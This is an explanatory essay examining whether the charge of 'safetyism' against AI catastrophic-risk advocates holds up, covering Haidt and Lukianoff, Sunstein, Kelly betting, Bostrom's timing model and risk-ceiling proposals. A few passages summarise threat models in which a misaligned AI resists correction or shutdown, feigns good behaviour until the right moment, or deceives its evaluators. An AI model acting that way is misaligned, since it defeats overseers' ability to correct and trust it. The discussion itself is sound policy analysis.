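# Safetyism as a charge against AI risk advocates

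## What safetyism means and how the charge reached AI

Safetyism is the habit of treating safety as a sacred value and refusing to give up any of it for other moral or practical goals. The free-speech advocate Greg Lukianoff and the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt popularized the word in a 2018 book about American universities. Since 2023, opponents of AI regulation have used it against risk advocates, the people who argue publicly that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that policy should guard against it. The accusation implies that risk advocates reason badly about danger in general, not just about the odds of an AI catastrophe, and that the rules they want would leave everyone worse off.

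### The campus argument

Lukianoff leads FIRE, an organisation that defends free speech at American universities. As he recalled in FIRE's *Catching up with ‘Coddling’ part one*, students had usually been allies in the fight against campus speech codes. From autumn 2013, many of them demanded such codes and asked universities to withdraw invitations to speakers. They gave medical-sounding reasons, saying that a speaker's presence would do psychological damage. Lukianoff knew from dealing with depression that cognitive behavioural therapy teaches patients to catch distorted habits of thought, such as catastrophizing, or leaping to the worst outcome. He thought administrators were modelling these habits, and that students who picked them up would grow more anxious.

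Lukianoff and Haidt set out the idea in *The Atlantic* in 2015 and expanded it into *The Coddling of the American Mind* (2018). They built the book around three "Great Untruths" that they believed adults were teaching the young: that what doesn't kill you makes you weaker, that you should always trust your feelings, and that life is a battle between good people and evil people.

In *The Safety Police*, Haidt and Lukianoff define safetyism as a culture in which people become "unwilling to make trade-offs demanded by other practical and moral concerns". In such a culture, safety wins "no matter how unlikely or trivial the potential danger".

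Haidt and Lukianoff's case against this culture rests on a feedback loop that they say "may" occur. Adults shield children from every imaginable danger, and the children become less resilient. The adults see the fragility and add more protection, which makes it worse. Haidt and Lukianoff compare this to keeping children away from peanuts, which they say was meant to prevent allergies but turned out to be a primary cause of them. Psychologists have since tried to measure safetyist beliefs in students. The argument works when the danger is small, exposure to it builds strength, and the fear itself does some of the harm.

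### From hurt feelings to physical danger

Part of the original complaint was that the meaning of "safety" had broadened. In a passage that Public Discourse (2021) quoted, Lukianoff and Haidt wrote that in the twentieth century the word "generally meant physical safety", and that on some campuses it had since undergone "concept creep" to include emotions. Their book also covered physical overprotection, in discussing paranoid parenting and the decline of free play, but the risks there were minor injuries. Within two years other writers were applying "safetyism" to a lethal virus.

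Pamela Paresky, the psychologist who coined the term, observed in *Safetyism Isn't the Problem* that people worried about the side effects of Covid lockdowns had started using it for social distancing they thought extreme. She agreed that it fitted some lockdown supporters, since officials were closing beaches and ordering people to wear masks outside despite growing evidence that the virus rarely spread outdoors. But she did not think it fitted a whole political side. Everyone tolerates some risk, she wrote, and each side was becoming more extreme by answering only the other's most extreme members. Her beach example also gives a usable test of the charge. If a restriction stays in place after the evidence for the danger has weakened, somebody is probably treating safety as sacred, because ordinary caution would have eased as the evidence changed.

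That same spring, the essayist Matthew Crawford argued that safety works like a ratchet: "The safer we become, the more intolerable any remaining risk appears", he wrote, and bureaucracies seldom give back emergency powers. This is a hunch based on what he saw on Californian beaches and closed mountain-bike trails near his home, and he offered no measurements to support it. American Compass' *On the true nature, and danger, of safetyism* makes the related argument that a rich and secure society comes to weigh possible losses far more heavily than possible gains.

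Works in Progress' *Anti-growth safetyism* (2022) extended the word to technology, using aviation, nuclear power and vaccine approval as examples. It distinguishes safetyism from ordinary compliance rules, which make business more expensive without stopping it. Safetyism, in its account, creates barriers that are nearly impossible to clear, because politicians get credit for promising protection and never have to explain why it is worth the lost growth.

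They then tried to check an estimate by the author J. Storrs Hall that the median American household would have earned $185,000 in 2011 if regulation had not grown. His figure is based on a model that measures regulation by counting pages of federal rules, and they did not trust it. Using a study of 15 rich countries, in a way they admitted was naive, they got about $117,000, compared with an actual median of about $70,000 at the time of writing. Both estimates concern regulation in general. Although they detested safetyism, they conceded that "there aren't data sets" for it, so they could not say what it cost.

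People have continued to use "safetyism" more loosely. A columnist for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) has seen critics use it to mock padded playground equipment and school crossing guards.

Much of the campus argument does not apply to physical catastrophes. A student who sits through an offensive lecture recovers and may become more resilient, so shielding that student can backfire. People killed in an epidemic do not recover, and alarm does not cause infection the way it can cause anxiety. The complaint about trade-offs still applies, since people can be fanatical about physical safety. Protection can also still backfire, but through a different mechanism. Instead of weakening individuals, it would have to make a society forgo a technology that saves lives or miss the small failures from which engineers learn.

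The 2018 definition describes the potential danger as "unlikely or trivial", and human extinction is not trivial. To apply the definition to AI, a critic therefore has to argue that extinction is unlikely, or show that risk advocates would demand the same measures however small the probability was.

### Haidt's later campaign

Haidt's work since the book makes it hard to use the concept against restrictions in general. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024) he blamed a childhood spent on phones for much of the decline in adolescents' mental health. Chicago Booth's *The Economic Costs of a Phone-Based Childhood* lists his remedies: no social media before 16, no smartphones before 14, phone-free schools, and more play in the real world. Governments have adopted similar restrictions. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *In conversation with Jonathan Haidt, author of The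 Anxious Generation* (2026), Australia was by April 2026 four months into a social media ban for under-16s, and France and Malaysia had passed their own bans. Haidt has also written about AI, though as a matter for parents. Newport's *What's Worrying Jonathan Haidt Now?* cites an article Haidt co-wrote, "Don't Give Your Child Any AI Companions".

In spiked's *How smartphones colonised childhood* (2024), an interviewer asked Haidt whether safetyism was a bigger problem than smartphones. Haidt replied that adults have overprotected children in the real world and underprotected them online. This was a smaller change in his position than it seems, because he and Lukianoff had already named smartphones and social media as a cause of the students' troubles in 2018. A reviewer in The Dispatch's *Welcome to Mars, Jonathan Haidt* argued that the two positions are compatible, since one can let children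 walk to school and still forbid them alcohol.

That comparison suggests that one of the concept's authors judges a restriction by whether exposure to the danger does people good. Walking to school teaches a child something, while drinking at twelve mostly does harm. For AI, the answer probably differs from case to case. Using a chatbot that makes mistakes may well teach people to check its answers, but they would learn little from an AI-assisted pandemic.

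Haidt has meanwhile faced a version of his own charge. ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally favours technology, argues in *The Flawed Narrative Driving Tech Bans for Kids* (2026) that the research on social media and depression does not support the certainty or urgency he attributes to it. Others, including Newport, think events have proved Haidt right. The two sides are arguing about evidence of harm, and using the word "safetyism" does not help either side make its case.

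### AI catastrophe in one sentence

In the debate over AI, catastrophic risk means the chance of mass death or lasting loss of human control, with extinction as the extreme case. The best-known warning about it is the Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced on 30 May of that year. The statement said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside other society-wide threats such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One route to such a disaster is deliberate misuse. Bova's *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* reports an example from Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, in which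 someone uses AI to make a bioweapon deadlier than any natural pandemic. Making such a weapon has always required rare expertise, and the fear is that a capable model would give that expertise to many more people.

The other route is loss of control, which doesn't require anyone to intend harm. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, summarise the worry in a few steps. An AI with superhuman capacities could use them to pursue any goal, and some goals might require destroying humanity. Developers need not have chosen such a goal. Training rewards behaviour that scores well, and what a system learns from those rewards may differ from what its developers intended, a problem researchers call misalignment. Engineers can fix this in a weak system, but a system that plans better than its overseers might work around their attempts to correct it, since a correction or a shutdown would keep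 it from reaching its goal. Each step is only a possibility, but the case for worry requires only that their combined probability is not negligible.

The Statement proposed no policy. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes its preamble, according to which the Statement was kept short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short text might open up discussion. The brevity also allowed people who agreed on little else to sign.

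### Three camps

The risk advocates who signed the 2023 statement have since divided over what to do. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates those who want to race safely to superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), because they think somebody will build it anyway, from those who do not want a race. A second statement in 2025, the subject of Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, split the two groups. The division matters for the charge of safetyism because someone who runs a company that builds frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, has plainly accepted some risk in exchange for something else.

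Hype critics hold that companies, or those who warn of doom, oversell AI's powers. They objected that the Statement focused on the wrong dangers. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023) quoted one critic who wanted people to worry about "real harms" that corporations were already doing in AI's name. The magazine's own writer accepted that there might be a risk of extinction, but was much more worried that AI would slowly fray society, as social media had. People in this camp often want regulation aimed at propaganda and bias.

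The charge of safetyism comes mostly from opponents of AI regulation, who think that new AI-specific rules would do more harm than they prevent. In a 2023 manifesto, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen listed "existential risk" among the names of a sixty-year "mass demoralization campaign" against technology. Not all technology enthusiasts share this view. Techdirt's *New Year's Message* (2023) quotes the passage but says that brushing such questions aside would limit growth. Andreessen's list also included the precautionary principle, which holds that serious possible harm justifies protective action before anyone has proved the harm. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* describes "AI safetyists" as followers of that principle and contrasts them with effective accelerationists, who believe that people learn about a technology only by pressing ahead with it.

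Opponents of regulation do not always distinguish between the other two camps. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* describes the "AI Doomers" as one of several factions that want to cripple AI through regulation, along with people concerned about misinformation, people concerned about algorithmic bias, and the Hollywood unions. By 2025 White House officials were dismissing warnings of catastrophe in similar terms.

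### "Against Safetyism"

Hobart and Huber (2023) made the first full statement of the charge in "Against Safetyism", an essay that the online magazine *Pirate Wires* published on 17 April 2023. Byrne Hobart writes *The Diff*, a newsletter on finance and technology, and Tobias Huber is a writer and technology founder. ChatGPT was then less than five months old, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, had just called for a six-month pause on advanced AI research. The appeal had no effect on the industry's pace, according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

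Hobart and Huber begin with the talk of demons and gods that followed ChatGPT's release. In this opening, which RealClearBooks reprinted, they discuss the paperclip maximizer, an AI that is given the goal of making paperclips and turns everything it can reach into them, and Roko's basilisk, a future AI that punishes people who failed to help create it. They object that such scenarios rest on questionable assumptions that often treat machines as human: that engineers cannot build in safety measures, that nobody can contain an AI, that natural selection will shape it, and that a superintelligence "will invariably turn evil".

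The complaint about speculation had some force in April 2023, when much of the public case consisted of thought experiments. The critics' list of assumptions applies to fewer arguments than they suggest. The argument that Cappelen and colleagues summarise does not depend on "invariably", or on "evil", since an indifferent machine with the wrong goal would be enough. To answer it, a critic has to show that the probability is very low, and weak points in the most lurid scenarios do not show that.

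Mike Solana, the editor of *Pirate Wires*, added a comment to the essay in which the charge first appeared, and his view was more mixed than the essay's title. Solana denied being a "blind accelerationist", said work in the field was as dangerous as it was important, and wrote that "concern, generally, is justified". He dismissed both complaints about racist computers and the idea of firebombing data centres. But he also suggested that the philosophy of safetyism was "perhaps, more dangerous than any of the field's most existential concerns".

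Hobart and Huber made the charge part of a broader argument about stagnation in *Boom* (2024). They argue that the decades before 1970 produced transformative inventions at great speed, that the present is an age of stagnation, and that the dynamics of financial bubbles can help restart progress. In a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day…*, they write that AI safetyism has become dominant in Silicon Valley, and that the obsession with alignment could slow the field so much as to "become an existential risk in itself". They group AI safetyism with opposition to nuclear energy, fracking and space exploration. They do not explain in the passage how slower progress in AI would create an existential risk. It would do so only if people needed advanced AI to escape some other catastrophe, or if stagnation were itself a permanent disaster.

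### Four claims inside the charge

The charge contains four claims about risk advocates: they refuse trade-offs, exaggerate the threat, make people less safe by protecting them, and hand power to the protectors. One can be true while the rest are false. An advocate might exaggerate the danger and still weigh it honestly against AI's benefits, and a badly drafted law could enrich a few companies even if the danger were real.

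Refusing trade-offs is a fault of reasoning, so the evidence for it lies in what advocates argue and demand. A commenter at The Roots of Progress, a newsletter about technological progress, complained that "massive benefits from AI are not being properly weighed against risks", and that anyone who waits for guaranteed alignment will wait for ever. Advocates would confirm the claim if they made the same demands however unlikely disaster was and however much medicine or growth would be lost. They would refute it by naming a level of risk they could accept, or conditions under which development may go ahead. A demand that sacrifices large benefits proves little by itself, because a person who sees a one-in-ten chance of extinction can reach it by weighing risks against benefits. The wording of the 2023 Statement counts mildly against the claim, since it ranks AI beside pandemics and nuclear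 war, dangers that governments trade off against other goods every year.

One can judge whether advocates inflate the threat by looking at how earlier warnings about technology turned out, what specialists believe, and whether people who worry about AI also overrate other dangers. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the forecast itself is hard to test. They have a stake in the question because they founded Mechanize, a company whose critics tell them its work will destroy the world. If they are right, their own side also has a problem, because nobody can show that a forecast is exaggerated if no observation could contradict it. Human survival so far is weak evidence against the forecast, since advocates expect the danger to come from systems more capable than today's. A better test is whether the advocates' nearer-term predictions come true, for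 instance about whether models deceive the people who evaluate them.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) supplies a mechanism, missing from *Boom*, by which protection could make people less safe. If a dangerous technology already exists, growth can lower total risk by bringing technical solutions sooner and by making society rich enough to spend more on safety. Earlier models assumed instead that a society would be perfectly safe if it stopped developing technology. The growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may be high. If growth is already below that rate, slowing it further reduces both income and safety. However, the result concerns technological growth as a whole, while risk advocates mostly want to slow one technology. It also doesn't establish whether the world is now growing faster or slower than the safest rate, so the claim that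 protection makes people less safe has to be tested against history. Cases in which caution killed more people than it saved would support the claim, and critics usually cite nuclear power. Safety rules that cut accidents while the technology kept spreading would count against it.

The suspicion about power predates the dispute over AI. A writer at National Review argued that where safety is the highest value, people learn that claiming to be unsafe is the best way to take control of institutions and the state. In AI policy, the worry is usually about regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the firms they were meant to restrain. The best evidence is in the text of laws: who gains authority, who must comply, what compliance costs, and when the powers lapse. Licences that only the largest developers could afford would support the charge, while duties that apply only to those developers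 would count against it. The heads of three leading AI companies signed the Statement, which is a reason to check for capture, but they could have signed out of fear, self-interest or both, and their signatures don't show who would gain from a law.

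## Whether guarding against extinction is an irrational trade-off

Critics who accuse risk advocates of refusing trade-offs often blame the precautionary principle, which calls for protecting against a danger before it is proven. People had good reason to adopt the principle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators often disregarded dangers such as asbestos for lack of scientific proof, and by the time researchers had linked asbestos to lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

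### Risks on every side

The best-known objection comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), he criticized the strong version of the precautionary principle, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He did not object to weak versions, such as the one in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures. His complaint about the strong version was that it gives no guidance, not that it is too cautious. There are risks on every side, so anyone who followed it consistently could neither act nor refrain from acting.

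Sunstein's example is arsenic in American drinking water. Keeping the old limit might, in the worst case, have led to more than 100 deaths a year. A stricter limit would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved as few as six lives. But spending can also cause deaths, since poorer people tend to be less healthy, and the lowest estimate Sunstein cites is one death for every $7 million of regulatory cost. On that estimate, the stricter limit could cause nearly 30 deaths a year. Sunstein did not vouch for the figure. Still, someone who must act on every plausible harm must act on this one too, and so can neither tighten the limit nor keep it. Drug approval raises the same difficulty, because long testing protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good ones from them.

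Sunstein thought people overlook the paralysis because they look at only one of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than forgone gains, and they focus on how bad an outcome would be while neglecting how likely it is. He called the second habit probability neglect, and it is very close to what critics mean by safetyism. An advocate who said that AI must stop because it might kill everyone, without considering how likely that is, would be making this mistake, as would an opponent who said that AI must go ahead because it might cure cancer.

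In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) defended precautions against worst-case scenarios that would be catastrophic. He argued that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and that politicians put off precautions whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later. He also relied on the distinction between risk, where one can put a probability on an outcome, and uncertainty, where one cannot.

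Sunstein (2024) suggests in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that AI may be a case of uncertainty. One appealing rule for such cases is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In an example Sunstein borrows from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, option A will bring either $100 or a bullet, option B will bring either $50 or a slap on the wrist, and nobody knows the odds. Most people would easily choose B, because the extra $50 matters so little. Gardiner, following John Rawls, recommends maximin only where people care little about what they give up by playing safe.

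AI doesn't fit that condition well, because the gains might include cures for major diseases, and few people are indifferent to those. Sunstein warns that maximin has serious problems if removing the worst case would impose high costs, eliminate large benefits or create new uncertain risks. But he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. His version of precaution requires regulators to consider the downsides of safety measures, so a risk advocate can adopt it without becoming a safetyist.

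### How unlikely is unlikely enough?

Sunstein's narrower principle does not settle how probable a catastrophe must be before it deserves attention. The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone may ignore it. Emergency rooms already work this way. Doctors treat many people for suspected heart attacks who turn out not to have had one, because sending a real case home is much worse than doing an unnecessary test. Criminal courts, by contrast, let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake.

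Price was replying to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering. He argued that the burden of proof falls on people who want to set the risk aside, who need to be extremely sure and to allow for the chance that they are mistaken. He did not claim to know that the risk was high. He recalled the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while engineers at the agency put the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

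The obvious objection is that a rule like this could justify anything. Philosophers call the problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary mugger who has no weapon but threatens a harm so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems worse than losing a wallet. If tiny probabilities count whenever the stakes are big enough, anyone can block any project by describing a sufficiently terrible outcome. Price accepts that the objection is reasonable and says that in practice we have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. He adds that the problem hardly matters for AI, where the probabilities that experts give are "very far from tiny". This is a fair reply, but it makes the argument depend on those experts' estimates, which critics also dispute.

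Price goes beyond asking which risks people may ignore and suggests how much risk might be acceptable. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he offers this rate as a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. With 8 billion people alive, a 1-in-10-million chance of extinction amounts to 800 expected deaths, about as many as now occur in the world every seven minutes. If advanced AI would save many lives, it is hard to justify holding out for that standard unless one gives great weight to all the people who might live in the future.

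Longtermists think the interests of future generations should count heavily in present decisions. Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to this view, but in *Longtermism's Limited Role* they see a problem with using it in public policy. They point out that one prominent longtermist argument goes too far, since it implies that humanity should guard against existential catastrophe even if people alive today had to make extreme sacrifices. They say democratic governments can't act on that argument and don't need to, because standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

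In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) values reducing AI risk the way governments routinely value reducing people's risk of death. At the value he uses, avoiding a 1% risk of dying is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. Spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. Most versions of his fuller model justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year, even with no value placed on future generations. This largely answers the mugging objection, because a 1% chance is not minuscule and the loss consists of ordinary deaths, valued as governments value them elsewhere.

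### Betting everything

In *Kelly Bets On Civilization* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander gives a different reason for treating extinction as special. He was answering the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had compared opponents of AI with the activists who fought nuclear power. Alexander agreed that blocking nuclear power had been a mistake and that technology in general is a great bet, but argued that nobody should stake everything on a bet, however good.

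Suppose a gambler with $1,000 can bet on a coin toss once a day at even odds, and guesses right 75% of the time. A bet of everything returns on average 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 times the stake, so five such bets in a row have an expected value of $1,000 × 1.5⁵, or $7,594. But the gambler has only a 0.75⁵, or about 24%, chance of guessing right all five times and ending up with $32,000, and a 76% chance of losing everything.

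The Kelly criterion, a rule from the theory of gambling and investment, picks the stake that makes wealth grow fastest over a long series of bets. If *p* is the chance of winning and *f* the fraction of wealth staked, a win multiplies wealth by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. The average growth rate per bet is then

*p* ln(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*),

which is highest when *f* = 2*p* − 1. For *p* = 0.75 that means staking half. After five bets the expected total is only $3,052, but the gambler cannot go broke, and the median result is $2,531 instead of zero.

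Alexander thinks most technologies resemble the half stake. Leaded petrol and thalidomide went badly, but society mostly recovered. A technology that could destroy the world is like staking everything. If people tried ten technologies like nuclear power, each with even odds of going well, some people would die in accidents and the rest would live in abundance. If they tried ten all-or-nothing technologies at the same odds, the chance that anyone survived would be (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

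The arithmetic is right, but the Kelly rule is stricter than Alexander wants. The formula gives a stake of 100% only when *p* = 1, so a strict follower would reject any technology with any chance of ending the world. The logarithm makes total loss infinitely bad, which amounts to the refusal of trade-offs that critics complain about. Alexander notes that even the first vaccination carried some minute risk of producing a pathogen that killed everyone, and he doesn't think that was a reason not to try it. But then he can't use the Kelly rule to decide which risks are small enough to take, and he has to look at the odds.

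Humanity's chance of surviving all ten technologies depends heavily on how risky each one is. Even odds of extinction work as an illustration, but if each technology carried a 1% chance, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving them all. At 0.1% each, the chance of survival would be about 99%.

AI may also not be one indivisible bet. Companies release one model after another, and a Kelly bettor would raise or lower the stake after seeing how each one turned out. This favours going step by step, with the option of stopping, over a ban. But it works only if people can detect failures while they are still small, and Alexander particularly fears that a faulty AI would pretend to work well and wait for the right moment to act. If he is right, people could learn little about the next step from a run of good results.

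The casino also differs from the real choice in that a gambler who walks away keeps the $1,000, while people who do without AI go on falling ill and dying. Alexander concedes this and says that a world where nobody ever tries to create AI would be "pretty depressing".

### The cost of waiting

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work helped make extinction from AI a serious subject, makes the harm of delay central to an argument for moving fairly fast. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since about 170,000 people already die every day, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

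He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have on average about 40 years left to live. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

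and this is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure comes from a model that leaves out the possibility of waiting, so it isn't a recommendation. When Bostrom adds safety research that lowers the risk over time, the best course often includes a delay, usually of months or a few years. The delay is shorter if safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon falls, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. In many of his scenarios it is best to move quickly until AGI, AI at roughly human level in all areas, is ready to deploy, and then to pause briefly while researchers study the actual system, though old and sick people have the most to lose from waiting.

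Bostrom's calculation counts only people who are alive now. The mathematician Olle Häggström attacks this in *Full speed ahead!*, and also complains that Bostrom neglects what people want and whether they have agreed to the gamble. Häggström suspects that most people would refuse even a small chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom similarly acknowledges that few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people was the correct stance, but that it might form part of a more plausible view. His argument does establish that people would die because of delay, and risk advocates have to weigh those deaths.

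One can write the trade-off as a simple inequality. A delay is worth having if

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *C*,

where *p*₀ is the probability of catastrophe without the delay, *p*₁ is the probability with it, *L* is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and *C* is the cost of the delay.

The table works through a hypothetical one-year delay that cuts the risk by a fifth, for two people who disagree about the danger. *L* is the lives of the 8 billion people now alive. *C* is the lives lost to the delay, on the assumption most favourable to speed, that AI would otherwise have ended all death immediately. At 170,000 deaths a day for 365 days, that is about 62 million.

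| | Starting risk of 10% | Starting risk of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk after the delay | 8% | 0.08% |
| Expected deaths avoided | 160 million | 1.6 million |
| Deaths during the delay | 62 million | 62 million |
| Is the delay worth having? | Yes | No |

A year's delay becomes worthwhile at a starting risk of about 4%. That threshold would be lower if one counted future generations, or assumed more realistically that AI would take years to bring the death rate down. It would be higher if the delay produced less safety progress, and a delay that produced none wouldn't be worthwhile at any starting risk. Both people in the table weigh the same costs equally, and they reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about the starting risk. The one who wants the delay may be wrong about that risk, but isn't treating safety as sacred.

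### Do advocates name a risk they would accept?

People who reason this way should be able to say how much risk they would tolerate, and some do. The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts of AI progress, has suggested capping the existential risk that each frontier company may run at, for example, 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) examines what such a cap would involve. A risk of 1% a month adds up to about 11% over a year, far more than anyone who refused to trade away safety would allow.

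The group can propose such a figure because it thinks the alternative is much worse. In its worked example, the chance of permanently losing control of AI is 75% if developers go at full speed, taking 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outdoes top human experts at almost everything. Gan builds a model around these judgments and asks whether a regulator could promise to keep the monthly risk near 1% without delaying any advance by more than a year, a limit meant to keep a rival from overtaking.

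On the group's assumptions, the final model would have about 57 times the permitted hazard if researchers learned nothing more about safety. They would need to halve the hazard almost six times. If a company devoted all its computing power to safety research, this would take at least 17 of the 30 months that the deadline allows. Gan then describes a policy that keeps both promises even if safety research is considerably less productive than the group assumes. Under this policy, there is an 8% risk of catastrophe, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy could keep both promises. Nobody has measured that productivity, so the figures are better for illustrating the general trade-off than for estimating its actual size.

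Other thresholds vary widely. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it surprising how easily risks of a few percent could turn out to be a rational gamble for humanity. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) is much stricter. It calculates that a benevolent planner choosing for society would accept a one-off chance of extinction only below 0.28%, and would never accept a continuing risk that grew as people became richer. That refusal follows from a calculation, though it sounds like safetyism, and different assumptions about the risk produce a different answer.

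Some advocates state conditions instead of a number. Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. He thinks requiring everyone's consent would amount to a complete prohibition, which would go too far. The 2025 statement on superintelligence called for a ban and also set conditions for lifting it.

The best candidates for the charge are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for a global ban with no end date. Bostrom notes that even they seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay. They also regard disaster as almost certain. When *p*₀ is close to 1, the inequality supports a very long wait even if the lost benefits are huge, so someone who held that belief and weighed the trade-off would be expected to demand such a ban. To show that they refuse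 trade-offs, a critic would have to show that they would demand the same ban if they thought the risk was, say, one in a million. The charge that risk advocates in general refuse trade-offs is false. It has more force against particular standards, such as Price's comparison with aviation, that set an acceptable level of risk without considering what people would lose while waiting to reach it.

### When safety measures backfire

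The claim that protection makes people less safe also has a purely theoretical version, which Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) published in *Philosophical Studies* as "AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?". They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only delay her fall until she is higher up, when it may kill her, so it would be kinder to refuse. Safety measures might likewise delay AI's first serious failure until the AI is powerful enough for that failure to be a catastrophe.

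The argument needs four assumptions:

- A safety failure will certainly happen at some point. Cappelen and colleagues suggest defining a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse one should expect things to be.
- Safety measures raise the level of power that one should expect AI to have reached by then.
- People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

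These assumptions don't hold for safety in general. Sterilising a scalpel, for example, does not make scalpels more dangerous over time, and Cappelen and colleagues say their argument does not apply to such measures.

An optimist will deny that failure is certain, since safety might improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that it will, because every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and near-perfect safety takes precision that destruction doesn't need. They add that even if safety and danger were evenly matched, chance would sometimes put danger ahead. These are good reasons to expect trouble, but they don't show that failure is certain. Without that certainty, the case against chalk weakens quickly, because if chalk gives the climber a real chance of reaching the top, her friend has to weigh that chance against the longer fall.

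Another reply is to limit the harm if prevention fails. Cappelen and colleagues think such efforts face the same obstacles as prevention, since some damage is irreversible and repairs have to be far more precise than the harm they undo. They make an exception for measures that both help prevent a disaster and limit its harm. They compare these to handles fixed to a cliff, which make a fall less likely and give a falling climber something to grab, and they concede that climbing with handles "could be a great idea".

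The argument's weakest point is probably its focus on the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, where the police can save only the village. Saving it means that the first attack will be bigger, but the police should obviously save it anyway. An early AI disaster likewise doesn't help unless people respond to it. If developers carry on as before, the small disaster just adds to the harm of the large one. If they respond by adding safeguards, then by the same argument those safeguards are harmful too. The early disaster would be worth having only if it led people to stop developing AI, or at least to stop making it more powerful.

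The argument is awkward for opponents of AI regulation because it assumes that AI threatens human existence, which most of them deny, and points towards halting AI development. A reader on LessWrong objected that Cappelen and colleagues had overlooked that a pause or halt is the main measure proposed by advocates such as Yudkowsky. A halt differs from the safety measures the argument criticizes, which let AI become more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues themselves mention bans on certain kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their view. Another reader remarked that people seem to be rushing ahead without any promising way to make AI safe. If so, withholding safety measures may not stop AI from becoming more powerful.

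Less dramatic forms of backfire are easier to believe. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* points out that selfish actors should be willing to take bigger gambles than would be good for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk. For example, a company might be willing to launch a system only if the chance of disaster were below 20%, and so hold back at 30%. If a new technique then cut the chance to 15%, the company would launch, and the risk from that system would rise from zero to 15%.

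Making AI obedient could also increase the danger from the people who control it. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, argues that the fundamental problem is how much power a superintelligent system would have or give its user. A doomsday cult could do enormous damage with a perfectly obedient system. This counts against relying on alignment alone, though it gives no reason to prefer a disobedient system.

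Pauses can also backfire. Gan distinguishes the danger of using a given model, which accumulates each month, from the danger of moving to a stronger one. Slowing down doesn't in itself make each step safer, and it adds months of exposure to the models already in use, so it lowers the total risk only if researchers use the time to make AI safer. The AI Futures Project's list of options includes a temporary pause in which all computing power goes to serving customers. In Gan's model, nobody learns anything about safety during such a pause, so the next step is just as dangerous afterward.

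## How earlier warnings about technology turned out

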